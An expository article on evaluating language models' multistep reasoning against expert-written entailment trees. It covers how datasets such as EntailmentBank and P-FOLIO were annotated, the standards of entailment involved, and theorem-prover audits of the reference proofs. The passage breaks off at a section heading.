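# Using expert-annotated proof trees to test whether a language model's multistep reasoning is valid

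## What a valid chain of inference is, and what an entailment tree records

A language model often writes out its reasoning when it answers a question, and that reasoning can be wrong even when the answer is right. To test the reasoning, an evaluator needs a reference to compare it with. One such reference for questions in ordinary language is an entailment tree, a proof in plain sentences that a trained person writes by combining known facts a few at a time until they yield the answer. The evaluator asks the model for a proof in the same form and compares the two.

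Suppose a school science test asks students to pick the mammal from a trout, a sparrow and a whale. A model replies that mammals breathe with lungs, that whales breathe with lungs, and that a whale is therefore a mammal. The answer and both facts are correct, but the conclusion does not follow from those facts. Sparrows also breathe with lungs, so the same argument would make the sparrow a mammal. A grader who looks only at the chosen option gives full marks and will not notice the fault until it leads to a wrong answer on another question. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) argues that marking only answers can inflate measured performance, because models sometimes reach correct answers through plausible but spurious inferences.

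Two papers measure how often models combine flawed reasoning with correct answers. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label whether a source text supported each step of models' written reasoning. Of the pieces of reasoning with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. The team picked its test cases from those on which automatic judges disagreed, so the figure describes hard cases. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) instead measures the share of correct answers that came with flawed reasoning. On ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions, that share was 46% to 61% for three small models. Reasoning was classed as flawed using an automatic score with a cut-off of 0.8, and a different cut-off would have given different percentages. Neither result transfers to the strongest models of late 2026, but both show that a correct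 answer can be weak evidence of correct reasoning.

### The parts of a tree

A *step* is one inference from a set of statements, the *premises*, to a single statement, the *conclusion*. The whale argument is one step with two premises. Many science questions need several steps, where the conclusion of one becomes a premise of the next.

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a format for question answering and introduced EntailmentBank, a dataset of 1,840 expert-written trees for ARC questions. In the paper's first example, the question is how eruptions might affect plants, and the answer is that they can cause plants to die. Rewriting the question and answer as one declarative sentence gives the *hypothesis*, the statement to prove. The sentences below follow the wording in *METGEN* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes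 a later system for building such trees.

| Label | Sentence | Role in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| sent1 | Eruptions emit lava | Not used |
| sent2 | Eruptions produce ash clouds | Leaf |
| sent3 | Plants have green leaves | Not used |
| sent4 | Plants will die without sunlight | Leaf |
| sent5 | Ash blocks sunlight | Leaf |
| int1 | Eruptions block sunlight | Intermediate conclusion |
| hypot | Eruptions can cause plants to die | Hypothesis |

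A *leaf* is a given fact, not derived from anything else. An *intermediate conclusion* is a new sentence derived from leaves or earlier conclusions and used as a premise in a later step. Here the ash clouds (sent2) and the fact that ash blocks sunlight (sent5) together give "Eruptions block sunlight". That sentence and sent4 then give the hypothesis, which is the root. The whole structure is the *entailment tree*. The two unused sentences are *distractors*, included to test whether the model leaves them out. The lava sentence is a fairly good distractor because lava does kill plants, but that fact is not in the list.

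A model has to output text, so Dalvi and colleagues write the tree as a line of labels:

```
sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight;
sent4 & int1 -> hypot
```

The ampersand means "and", the arrow means "entails", and a semicolon separates the steps. The order of the premises around an ampersand does not matter. The steps run from the leaves to the hypothesis. Only the intermediate conclusion is written out, because it is the only sentence that was not in the input. The rest are references to the list.

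An entailment tree records how the supporting sentences combine, as well as which ones they are. A list of sent2, sent4 and sent5 would only identify the evidence, and a model can choose the right evidence and still combine it incorrectly. Dalvi and colleagues report a case where the question was whether a person can see someone in a dark room, and the correct answer was no. Their model chose the correct leaves, but then combined "a person is in a dark room" with "a person is looking into the dark room" and concluded that the person outside can see the one inside, which contradicts the answer it was supposed to prove.

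The *gold tree* is the expert's tree for a given question, used as the reference for scoring. A *valid tree* is any tree in which every derived statement follows from its immediate premises, regardless of who wrote it or what shape it has. For example, "Eruptions block sunlight" has to follow from sent2 and sent5 alone, without help from other sentences on the list. When Dalvi and colleagues examined their model's invalid steps by hand, the most common error was using knowledge that was somewhere in the input but not among the premises of that step.

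Validity does not require true leaves. Logicians keep the word *sound* for an argument that is valid and also has true premises.

### What it takes for a conclusion to follow

The strict standard comes from logic. In the formulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* offers as a first attempt, an argument is valid if it is impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion untrue. Arkoudas and Batzoglou separate two ways of meeting that standard from a looser relation that people often accept in its place:

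- *Formal entailment* depends only on the form of the sentences. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall", and would do so whatever "tall" and "thin" meant.
- *Semantic entailment* depends on what the words mean. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight".
- *Implicature* is what a speaker suggests without strictly committing to it. "Some students managed to pass the exam" suggests that some did not, yet the sentence would still be true if they all had.

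The volcano tree fails the strict standard at both steps. The first step fails because an eruption on the sea floor may block no sunlight, and a thin ash cloud may block very little. The second fails because plants survive without sunlight every night, so the ash has to stay long enough to harm them, and no sentence in the tree guarantees that it will.

Dalvi and colleagues use a weaker standard, under which each conclusion must be one that "a person would typically infer" from its premises. Work on these trees uses *entailment* in this sense, and the wording comes from a series of competitions in the 2000s on recognising when one text implies another. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the organisers of the first competition, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain.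 Their example is the inference that a cardinal killed in a shootout in May 1993 died in 1993. He could have been wounded in the shootout and died the next year, but the organisers marked the inference as true. Later guidelines, reproduced in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), also let annotators presuppose common knowledge, for instance that the president of a country is one of its citizens.

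One reason to accept this looser standard is that ordinary sentences leave so much out. *Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, gives the example of inferring "There are Algerians in France" from "There are Algerians in Paris". Any reader would make the inference, but it is not strictly valid, since Paris could in principle come to belong to another country. An expert who had to close every such gap would add so many undisputed premises that a four-sentence explanation would become hard to follow.

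Strict logic also makes entailment too broad. A contradiction strictly implies every statement, and a handful of axioms strictly implies theorems that no reader could see in them. Korman and colleagues reject both as cases of one text entailing another. They note that each line of a long proof may obviously follow from the line before, while the last line does not obviously follow from the first. Entailment in this looser sense is therefore not transitive, since A can entail B and B can entail C without A entailing C. This is the reason to have a tree, because its intermediate conclusions let a reader follow an inference that nobody would make in one step.

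The loss of precision compounds, though. If each step in a chain of five held in 95% of cases, and the failures were independent, the whole chain would hold in about 77%. Even if every step in a tree looks fine to a sensible reader, the tree can still give its hypothesis fairly modest support.

Sensible readers also disagree about which inferences count as valid. *BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023), a dataset of 3,000 single steps, gives an example on which people may disagree: "plutonium is not fissile, plutonium is radioactive, so plutonium is dangerous." *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) attributes this disagreement to the lack of a clear protocol. Without careful instructions, annotators struggle to decide where to set the threshold between strict deduction and fallible common sense.

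A deeper objection is that "what people would typically infer" describes people's habits without setting a standard for them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call it "entailment by democracy". People commit well-known fallacies, and a model that copied them could score well against labels based on majority opinion. For example, a reader who already knows that whales are mammals may well accept the whale argument. Korman and colleagues propose asking instead what a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring. Under that wording, the whale step correctly fails. So does the inference from "John entered a million-ticket raffle" to "John lost the raffle". They do not count its conclusion as entailed, although it is overwhelmingly probable. Somebody must then judge what counts as justified, which is much of the case for using trained experts.

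### Four different questions about a proof

A model's reasoning can be good in at least four senses. These often go together in practice, but reasoning can fail in any one sense and still be good in the other three.

A valid entailment tree can still have false leaves. One of BaRDa's illustrative examples is the argument that a penny is made of copper and copper is magnetic, so a penny is magnetic. The example marks all three statements as true. The step is valid, but copper is not magnetic in the everyday sense, and a magnet will not pick it up. A model that believed both premises, relied on them and reproduced this reference exactly would have a valid tree, a perfect match and an accurate account of its own reasoning, but one of its premises would be false. A true conclusion does not guarantee true premises either. Clark and colleagues also include the argument that armor is made of wood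 and wood conducts electricity, so armor conducts electricity. The step is valid and the conclusion happens to be true, even though both premises are false.

A step can be invalid even when its premises and conclusion are all true. For example, "armor is made of metal" and "metal conducts heat" don't entail that armor conducts electricity, because the premises mention only heat. If this step is the only thing wrong with a model's tree, the tree still matches the gold tree, so the expert must have made the same mistake. This is plausible when the expert knows the answer in advance and the right fact appears next to a very similar one. An expert's tree is therefore only as good a reference as the checks on its steps.

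**Does the tree match the expert's?** The volcano facts allow a second proof:

```
sent4 & sent5 -> int1: Ash can cause plants to die;
sent2 & int1 -> hypot
```

This tree uses the same three leaves as the gold tree, and its steps are just as good. But it pairs the premises differently and reaches a different intermediate conclusion, so it loses points when compared with the gold tree. Dalvi and colleagues treat the gold tree as the only valid one, ignoring the order of its premises, because this makes automatic scoring feasible, and they acknowledge that this is an approximation. They also give a real example, a question about chocolate melting in the sun, for which their model built a valid tree from the gold leaves with a different structure and different intermediate conclusions.

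A proof that matches the gold tree does not show that the model used it to reach its answer. A model that has seen the volcano question before could remember the answer and, when asked for a proof, reproduce the gold tree exactly. The leaves would be true and the steps would follow, but the proof would have played no part in producing the answer. The standard task comes close to building this in, because Dalvi and colleagues give the model the hypothesis, which already contains the answer, as part of its input.

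Pham and colleagues distinguish *context faithfulness*, which is whether the source text supports each step, from *process faithfulness*, which is whether the written reasoning reflects how the model actually decided. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model that states and actually relies on a claim its source contradicts has process faithfulness but not context faithfulness. Inspecting a tree cannot establish process faithfulness, which requires experiments on the model, such as changing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

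## Writing the expert trees

Dalvi and colleagues describe how they made EntailmentBank's gold trees in enough detail to follow the work from the question to the finished tree. Experts have since written similar structures for court opinions and clinical notes. Proofs can also come from formal logic, where a computer can check or write the steps.

### The questions and the facts

ARC contains 7,787 multiple-choice science questions. Dalvi and colleagues picked 1,840 at random and kept only the correct option for each. They took most of their facts from WorldTree. In *WorldTree* (2018), Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues wrote explanations by hand for about 1,680 questions from the third to fifth grades. Each explanation is a set of sentences that share words with one another. EntailmentBank uses the second version of WorldTree. According to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations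 in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021), that version holds about 9,000 facts in 82 tables, one for each kind of knowledge, such as what class a thing belongs to, what its parts are or what causes it. Its explanations average six facts.

A WorldTree explanation contains roughly the right facts for a proof, but it is not yet one because it does not show which facts combine or what follows from them. According to *Ranking Facts for Explaining Answers to Elementary Science Questions* (2021), each fact had to share words with the question, the answer or another fact in the explanation, and the facts together had to read as a logically coherent passage. The explanation does show what role each fact plays. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) distinguishes *central* facts, which explain the concept behind the question, from *grounding* facts, which connect a general term in a central fact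 to the particular thing in the question. In a question about mirrors, "reflective objects reflect light" would be central and "a mirror is a reflective object" would be grounding.

### From worksheet to tree

Dalvi and colleagues trained three annotators, a mix of graduate and undergraduate students, to write trees that met five guidelines:

- *Entailment.* Each conclusion reasonably follows, in the everyday sense, from the statements directly below it.
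- *Fine grain.* Each step makes a single inference, such as placing one thing in a class, joining two facts or applying one rule.
- *Explicitness.* The tree contains, as an informal goal, everything a young child would need to know to answer the question.
- *Composition.* Simpler facts build up into more complex conclusions.
- *Relevance.* The tree ends in the hypothesis.

The annotators worked in a drag-and-drop tool that showed a ranked pool of possibly relevant facts for each question. Two classifiers trained on WorldTree's records scored every fact in the corpus. The top 20 facts from each classifier went into the pool, and another model ranked them.

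The annotator first filled in a worksheet, sorting the facts that seemed likely to appear in the tree under labels such as "core" and "grounding". The annotator then built the tree, usually from the bottom up, by writing a conclusion that followed from some of the leaves, using it as a premise higher up, and continuing until a conclusion directly answered the question. If the pool lacked a needed fact, the annotator wrote one.

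Working upwards helps validity because the author writes each conclusion while looking at its premises. An author who works back from the hypothesis will stay on topic more easily, but may be more tempted to write whatever premise the hypothesis needs. Neither order removes the basic problem that the author already knows the answer, which is partly why it helps that a different author then reviewed each step separately and suggested edits.

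The whole process took about 20 minutes per question, or roughly 600 paid hours for the dataset. At that rate, producing 200 new trees for school science would take about 67 hours. The 1,840 trees contain 5,881 steps, so each step took about six minutes of labour. An average tree has 7.6 nodes (sentences, counting the hypothesis) and 3.2 steps, though the paper's introduction gives older averages of 6.6 and 2.7. A typical step joins two premises.

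The trees vary widely around these averages. Half have only one or two steps, and the rest have between 3 and 17. Researchers studying long chains of reasoning can therefore use only about half of the trees, and should report results for those separately.

### Six kinds of inference

Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 random steps and sorted them into six kinds. The table gives shortened versions of their examples for three.

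| Kind of inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Reflective objects reflect light; a mirror is a reflective object | A mirror reflects light |
| Inference from a rule | Species with similar characteristics may share an ancestor; rhinoceroses and horses have similar characteristics | Rhinoceroses and horses may share an ancestor |
| Inferring a class from properties | A compound consists of two or more elements chemically combined; sodium chloride consists of two elements chemically combined | Sodium chloride is a compound |

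*Further specification or conjunction* combines the details of two facts into one sentence. *Property inheritance* applies a general property to a particular thing. For example, hard things can give protection and an animal's shell is hard, so the shell can give protection. *Sequential inference* puts stages in order, such as the flow of genetic information from DNA to RNA to proteins. About a third of the sampled steps applied a rule specific to the subject.

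The sodium chloride step has the same form as the faulty argument about whales and lungs. It is valid only if the reader takes the first premise as a definition, so that *anything* with that make-up counts as a compound. Most readers will, but an author can make the step valid even on a strict reading by writing "anything that consists of two or more elements chemically combined is a compound".

### How small a step should be

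Small steps are easier to check, and when one fails, the evaluator knows where the reasoning went wrong. According to *Mastering Olympiad-Level Physics with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written physics solutions are hard to check when a step combines several inferences or applies a physical law without stating it. The paper's remedy is to rewrite the solution until each step is a single inference that a reader can verify. EntailmentBank's guidelines on fine grain and explicitness call for annotators to do much the same from the start.

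But every extra step needs another intermediate conclusion, and a second author might choose a different one. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (Brena, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how much this matters. It covers 42 US federal tax opinions on corporate reorganisations, dating from 1935 to 1987. Two law students with backgrounds in tax and corporate law built argument trees for the opinions, after six hours of training and three practice cases. They marked passages as general rules, analyses that apply rules to the facts, or final conclusions, and drew links to show which passages supported which. They produced 43 trees, the deepest with ten levels.

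Both students independently annotated ten of the opinions. For each of these, a law professor chose the version that better followed the guidelines rather than merging the two, so every released tree is one person's coherent reading of the case.

The students often disagreed about direct links. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.02 to 0.12 when each passage could be paired with at most one of the other student's passages. Some of the disagreement arose because one student marked longer or shorter stretches of text than the other. With a looser pairing that allowed for this but matched only passages with the same label, kappa rose to 0.36 for direct links and was 0.59 for *paths*. A path exists if one passage supports another by any route. For example, if one student links a rule directly to the court's ruling and the other links it through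 an intermediate finding, they disagree about the direct links but agree that the rule supports the ruling.

These numbers probably overstate the disagreement to expect in school science, where authors build their own arguments from ready-made sentences. Judges write for other lawyers and don't lay their opinions out as proofs. Still, I expect a milder form of the same pattern elsewhere, with people agreeing more readily about what supports a conclusion than about the exact steps in between. So there is a good case for checking a proof in small steps, but a weaker one for treating an author's division into steps as the only correct one.

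### How much common knowledge to state

In EntailmentBank, the imaginary reader is a young child who knows little, so an author has to write down that a mirror is a reflective object. Stating such facts brings each step closer to strict entailment and leaves the model less room to skip a premise. It also makes trees longer, and authors still can't state everything.

The tax opinions show how hard it is to decide when to stop adding steps. Brena and colleagues let annotators insert an unstated rule or analysis only when strictly necessary. Over the same ten opinions, one student inserted 11 and the other 30. In one version of the comparison, of the 64 places where both students could have inserted something, both did in 2, only one did in 21, and neither did in 41. Kappa was slightly below zero, so the students agreed no better than chance about where an argument needed an extra step.

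"Strictly necessary" evidently meant different things to two people with similar training. Guidelines would probably work better if they named the kinds of fact to include. WorldTree's roles are a starting point because they separate central and grounding facts from background facts and "lexical glue", which the inference does not strictly need. A reviewer can check whether an annotator followed an instruction to state every grounding fact and leave out the background.

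### Whether authors may add facts

No corpus contains every fact that a tree needs, so EntailmentBank's annotators could add missing science facts and statements about the situation in a question, such as "A ball rolls down a hill." Without these additions, they would have had to drop the question or write a step whose premises didn't fully support its conclusion.

An annotator who knows the answer can always write a premise that makes the last step work. In the extreme case, the premise restates the hypothesis, and the tree is valid but worthless as an explanation. A separate review should therefore check whether each added fact is true and how much of the hypothesis it already contains. EntailmentBank's tool makes added facts easy to find by showing corpus sentences in white and the annotator's own sentences in orange.

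For *DiReCT* (2024), nine physicians annotated the reasoning that leads from a clinical note to a diagnosis, and three senior medical experts checked their work. When a note did not contain enough observations to support the diagnosis, perhaps because it omitted a test, the physicians added plausible ones. This is reasonable for testing whether steps follow, because validity does not depend on whether the leaves are true. It is less suitable for testing how a model handles real notes, which have gaps.

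### Who counts as an expert

For school science, few people can already break an argument into steps, but students can learn to do it with training. Untrained crowdworkers have mostly produced simpler material. In the crowdsourced datasets that Dalvi and colleagues use for comparison, an inference averages between 2 and 2.9 facts, compared with 7.6 in EntailmentBank. Tax law and medicine also require knowledge of the subject, and people who have both this knowledge and the skill are expensive to hire.

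Some teams now save expert time by having a language model write the first draft. In *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026), a model drafted trees of legal rules and their exceptions, and six legally trained annotators corrected them, producing 2,290 trees in about 232 expert-hours, or six minutes a tree. In a sample of 200 drafts, only 80 had the right structure before correction. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) used a model to annotate Chinese legal decisions and had a legal expert review each document item by item. This yielded 59,771 step labels for 1,389 decisions, about 43 per decision.

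However, a reviewer may approve a draft that is plausible but wrong, and even a well-corrected draft can still divide the argument where the model tends to. Scoring models by their overlap with these trees may therefore unfairly favor the model that wrote the drafts. To check for this bias, the statute project had people write some of the trees from scratch and had a different model draft another set for comparison. Any test built from model drafts should include at least some trees that people wrote from scratch.

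### Human proofs for formal logic problems

Formal logic offers a stricter standard than what a person would typically infer. *P-FOLIO* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects human-written proofs for FOLIO, an existing set of logic problems in English. Each problem has premises and a conclusion, and the solver must decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. FOLIO also includes every premise and conclusion in first-order logic, a formal notation that a computer can reason with.

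Six college and graduate students with a background in logic wrote the proofs. For each step they recorded one or two premises, the new sentence that followed from them and the name of the inference rule. Proofs of up to five steps took five minutes on average, and longer ones about an hour. The students then checked one another's work in pairs. They wrote only one proof for each problem, although in a pilot different annotators sometimes proved the same conclusion in different ways.

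Naming the rule makes annotators say *why* a step follows. It also revealed that early on they were using some rules that seemed right but were invalid, so Yu and colleagues had them verify each unusual rule with a logic tool before using it. The guidelines warn about one such mistake. Suppose every guest drinks tea or coffee but not both, and every tea drinker takes milk. It does not follow that every guest either takes milk or drinks coffee but not both, because a coffee drinker may also take milk. Yet the guidelines' list of approved rules includes one that makes nearly the same mistake, deriving "A or B, but not both" from "A or B, or both".

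The proofs also read less naturally than EntailmentBank's. The proof for a problem about the LaLaurie House includes the sentence "The LaLaurie House is not a skyscraper or is not a skyscraper", and a further step then removes the repetition. A person explaining the reasoning would leave that sentence out, but a rule-by-rule proof needs it.

Ansari and Liza (2026) audited human-written proofs in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*. They had a language model translate the steps into first-order logic, then used Z3, an automated solver, to test whether each step followed from the premises its author cited. They kept 386 proofs whose problems had usable formal translations, and only 202 of these passed every check.

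Most of the failures came from incomplete citations rather than bad reasoning. Of the 1,305 steps that Z3 could test, 230 did not follow from their cited premises, but 191 of those did follow from the problem's full list of premises. One proof concludes that some German politician sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag, but cites only the premise that Heinrich Schmidt sat in both. It omits the problem's premise that he was a German politician. Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 steps by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to the automatic translation and 7 to errors in the dataset's annotations.

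Outright reasoning errors affected under 2% of the tested steps, which is reassuring. The missing citations still matter in a reference tree, because each conclusion in a valid tree must follow from its *immediate* premises. A model that cited both facts about Schmidt would not match the human proof, even though its own proof would be better.

### Proofs that a machine generates

A program can avoid these slips by producing the problem and its proof together. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) used small logic programs of facts and rules, derived what followed from them, and turned the results into English with templates. In one example, the facts are that Charlie is blue and big, and the rules are that blue people are kind, kind people are young, and anyone big and young is quiet. It follows that Charlie is quiet.

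Each of the five main datasets has 100,000 questions, with proofs up to five levels deep. Because the problems are small and fully formal, the program can also list every proof of an answer, and some questions have more than 3,000. An evaluator can therefore accept any of these proofs, which is impossible with a single expert tree.

The synthetic language is unnatural. Its rules link unrelated properties, such as being blue and being kind, and one version of the data counts any statement that the program cannot prove as false, which is not how people treat gaps in what they know. But this artificiality also prevents a model from getting the answer from what it already knows about the world, as it does in PrOntoQA, a similar synthetic collection. One companion dataset of 40,000 questions uses crowdworkers' paraphrases of the facts and rules to make the wording more varied, though the underlying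 logic remains artificial.

Quesnel and Sileo (2025), in *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem*, use real mathematics instead of invented rules. Their program takes axioms for a field such as geometry or set theory from TPTP, a long-standing library of axioms and problems for automated theorem provers. It then runs a prover called E, which derives as many consequences as it can before time runs out and records the statements each one was directly derived from. A second program selects the theorems that look most interesting, using measures such as how rarely their concepts appear together in the axioms.

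The proof-graph task uses only proofs in which every derived statement has exactly two parents. A model receives all the statements in shuffled order and has to recover the parents. A topology example has 16 statements, nine of them derived. A second prover, Vampire, can then check whether each step in the model's answer follows, so a correct step earns credit even if it differs from the original proof.

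No language model takes part in writing these proofs, and the program can produce new ones on demand. But the statements look like this:

```
disjoint(X1,complement(X2)) | ~subset(X1,X2)
```

The bar means "or" and the tilde means "not". In words, if one set lies inside another, it shares no members with whatever is outside the second set. The prover also chooses steps to suit its search, so their size has little to do with what a reader would find clear. A high score on this task is good evidence that a model can follow formal structure, but the task does not involve deciding what an ordinary sentence implies and which unstated facts an argument needs, which took up most of the time spent building EntailmentBank.

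## Checking that the expert trees are themselves valid

EntailmentBank's trees have no machine check of this kind. They rest on the annotators' judgement, so any mistake they missed becomes part of the answer key. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) measured how a faulty key affects scores on a related task, translating FOLIO's sentences into first-order logic. When they corrected the reference translations, three models' scores rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, and the strongest model gained the most.

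### What people found when they checked by hand

*Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas, 2021) examines human-written explanations from three datasets. In e-SNLI, a single sentence explains why one description of a scene implies another. QASC usually gives two facts for a science question, and WorldTree gives between one and 16. The researchers translated a sample of explanations into formal logic by hand, judged whether each hypothesis followed from its explanation, and looked for facts the argument did not need.

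By this test, about 63% of the explanations in e-SNLI were valid, compared with 39% in WorldTree and about a quarter in QASC. Some of the invalid explanations were incomplete arguments and others contained clear logical errors, though they had seemed coherent.

The WorldTree result matters most because EntailmentBank took most of its leaves from WorldTree. But it is a poor estimate of the validity of EntailmentBank's trees, because only EntailmentBank required each conclusion to follow from the statements below it.

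### A premise that readers supply themselves

Missing premises are hard to spot because readers fill them in without noticing. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from QASC. The hypothesis is that some viruses have a coating of phospholipids. The explanation is that some viruses have an envelope made of phospholipids and proteins, and that proteins sometimes form a virus's coat.

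This inference has a gap, although most readers would accept it. The hypothesis is about a *coating*, while the only fact that mentions phospholipids is about an *envelope*. A reader who pictures an envelope wrapped around a virus treats the two words as equivalent. The fact about proteins makes the gap harder to see because it mentions coats, though not phospholipids. A theorem prover treats "envelope" and "coating" as unrelated labels, so the proof fails. It succeeds once someone adds that an envelope is a type of coating, and the fact about proteins is then unnecessary.

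An *enthymeme* is an argument whose stated premises do not suffice for its conclusion. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing premise: a fact about the subject, such as the one about envelopes, and a conditional that justifies the step from the premises to the conclusion. An added conditional needs closer scrutiny because it can contain the whole inference.

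*Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) includes a case where this nearly happens. The premise describes a woman perusing a photo album, and the hypothesis is that there is a lady with a book. The original explanation already included the fact that a photo album is a type of book, and a language model first added that a woman can be called a lady. The proof still failed because the explanation didn't include the fact that a person who peruses a thing is *with* it. The model then added that if a woman is perusing a photo album, she is with a book. The proof passed, but that conditional covers almost the whole step from premise to hypothesis, and the proof no longer needs the fact that albums are books.

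In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), a language model also proposes the missing premise, and a solver tests whether the conclusion then follows. The solver can confirm only that the premise is strong enough for the conclusion to follow, so a person still has to review the premise.

### How the theorem-prover audit works

Translating explanations by hand takes people who know formal logic, so researchers have tried to automate it. In Explanation-Refiner, the 2024 system, a language model does the translation, which is called *autoformalisation*, and a program called Isabelle/HOL searches for a proof. Faithful-Refiner, from 2025, added more checks on the translation. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose-and-Formalise*, then introduced LLM-TP Tree, which checks an argument one step at a time:

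1. *Build a tree.* A language model receives the premises and the hypothesis and writes intermediate conclusions that connect them.
2. *Split the sentences.* The model breaks each sentence into atomic claims, which are short statements that each make one point. A classifier removes any claim that the original sentence does not entail.
3. *Translate the claims.* The model starts from a bare logical template, then fills in the things involved, the events, and who or what plays which part in each event.
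4. *Prove each node from the bottom up.* Isabelle takes the premises of the lowest step as axioms and tries to prove every atomic claim in its conclusion. A conclusion that passes becomes a premise for the step above.
5. *Repair the nodes that fail.* The prover's error report points to the premises involved. The model rewrites those and tries the step again.

The table gives the percentage of arguments that passed. Each range covers the same five language models.

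| Dataset | Explanation-Refiner, first pass | Faithful-Refiner, first pass | LLM-TP Tree, first pass | LLM-TP Tree, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 9–17 | 14–25 | 17–23 | 69–79 |
| FOLIO | 45–56 | 53–71 | 62–85 | 80–95 |
| ProofWriter | 53–64 | 60–84 | 73–92 | 90–98 |

For the EntailmentBank row, Quan and colleagues sampled 150 questions and kept the experts' facts and the hypothesis, but a language model wrote the intermediate conclusions and decided how to combine the facts. The row therefore does not measure the experts' own trees, because a failure can come from a bad step that the model wrote. After repair, the model has also written some of the premises.

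The rates also depend heavily on the checker. On the same EntailmentBank questions, with the same expert facts, the first-pass rate ranges from 9% to 25% depending on the system and the language model. ProofWriter is a useful control because a program derived each answer from the given facts, so a valid proof always exists. Under LLM-TP Tree, 8% to 27% of its arguments still fail at first, and none of these failures is caused by insufficient facts.

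Building a tree did not raise the first-pass rate on EntailmentBank either. LLM-TP Tree and Faithful-Refiner both averaged about 20% across the five models. The tree helped during repairs, where it could direct the model to a particular step.

### Three causes of a failed proof

An inference is **invalid** if its conclusion does not follow from its premises and any added sentence that would make it follow is either false or assumes the point at issue. One example is the earlier argument that armor conducts electricity because it is made of metal and metal conducts heat. Adding "whatever conducts heat conducts electricity" would complete the proof, but that sentence is false because diamond conducts heat but not electricity.

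The missing premise may be **an unstated commonplace**, a true sentence that any reader would grant, as in the virus example. Whether leaving it out is a fault depends on the standard. The step can meet EntailmentBank's everyday standard of entailment, but it fails as a strict proof and falls short of the guideline on explicitness.

In a bad translation, the step holds in English, but the formulas do not express what the sentences mean. In one theory printed in *Decompose-and-Formalise*, the facts are that melting means changing from a solid to a liquid by increasing heat energy, and that chocolate melts in the sunlight. The hypothesis is that chocolate changes from a solid to a liquid in the sunlight. The experts' facts are enough for a reader of English, but the translation turns "melting" and "melts" into two separate predicates with nothing to connect them, so the definition of melting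 never applies to the chocolate.

Translation errors are common. In a hand check of 100 translated theories for each model, Quan and colleagues found that 33% of GPT-4o's theories for WorldTree assigned a variable to the wrong role or thing, 16% had a quantifier error, such as "every" for "some", and 8% had the wrong implication. The formulas supplied with a dataset can also be wrong. Brunello and colleagues found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the 275 FOLIO problems they inspected. With the original formulas, a solver's answer differed from the dataset's 18% of the time, and only about 2% of cases were due to unstated background knowledge.

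A worked example in *Decompose-and-Formalise* contains a quantifier error. The final formula for "A forest fire would cause deer to die or leave a woodland" quantifies over *all* events, but it should require only that *some* event occurs. Taken literally, the formula means that if there is a forest fire, a deer and a woodland, then either every event is the death of that deer or every event is its departure from the woodland.

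### Bad translations can also make a proof pass

The 2025 paper uses the same forest fire example, with a more worrying result. One of WorldTree's facts defines a wildfire as a forest catching fire, but the translation treated "forest fire" as a separate predicate, and the first proof failed. The model repaired it by adding that a forest fire is a kind of wildfire, which any reader could already tell from the definition.

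The repaired proof passed, but it relied on a mistranslation of another fact. The translation turned "Natural disasters can cause animals to leave an environment" into a rule that in any natural disaster every animal leaves every environment. Because the translation dropped "can", the proof derives the hypothesis from a premise that is clearly false.

Errors like this barely affect pass rates. When Quan and colleagues removed the stage that corrects quantifiers, DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate on QASC rose from 90% to 93%, while the share of its theories with quantifier errors rose by ten percentage points. Ansari and Liza had better results with P-FOLIO, whose sentences are simpler. They read 50 steps that had passed their solver and judged 46 of the translations faithful.

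Splitting sentences into atomic claims can also make a proof too easy. LLM-TP Tree's classifier tests whether each claim follows from the sentence, but not whether the claims together preserve its meaning. The example in the system's instructions splits "Professional actors are in a summer performance" into three claims: the people are professional, they are actors, and the performance is during summer. The fact that the actors are in the performance is lost. If splitting a hypothesis drops part of its meaning in this way, the prover only has to prove the rest.

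Automatic checks on translation are limited. One converts each formula back into rough English and scores its similarity to the original sentence. In the 2025 paper's example, "The boy is inside of the building" comes back as "Boy in side", which omits the building but still scores 0.81, close to LLM-TP Tree's average of 0.82 on EntailmentBank. A more dependable check looks for contradictions among the premises, since contradictory premises entail everything. Faithful-Refiner replaces the hypothesis with "False" and tests whether the prover can still prove it. If it can, the original pass is meaningless because the axioms contradict one another.

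### What the low first-pass rate shows about the experts

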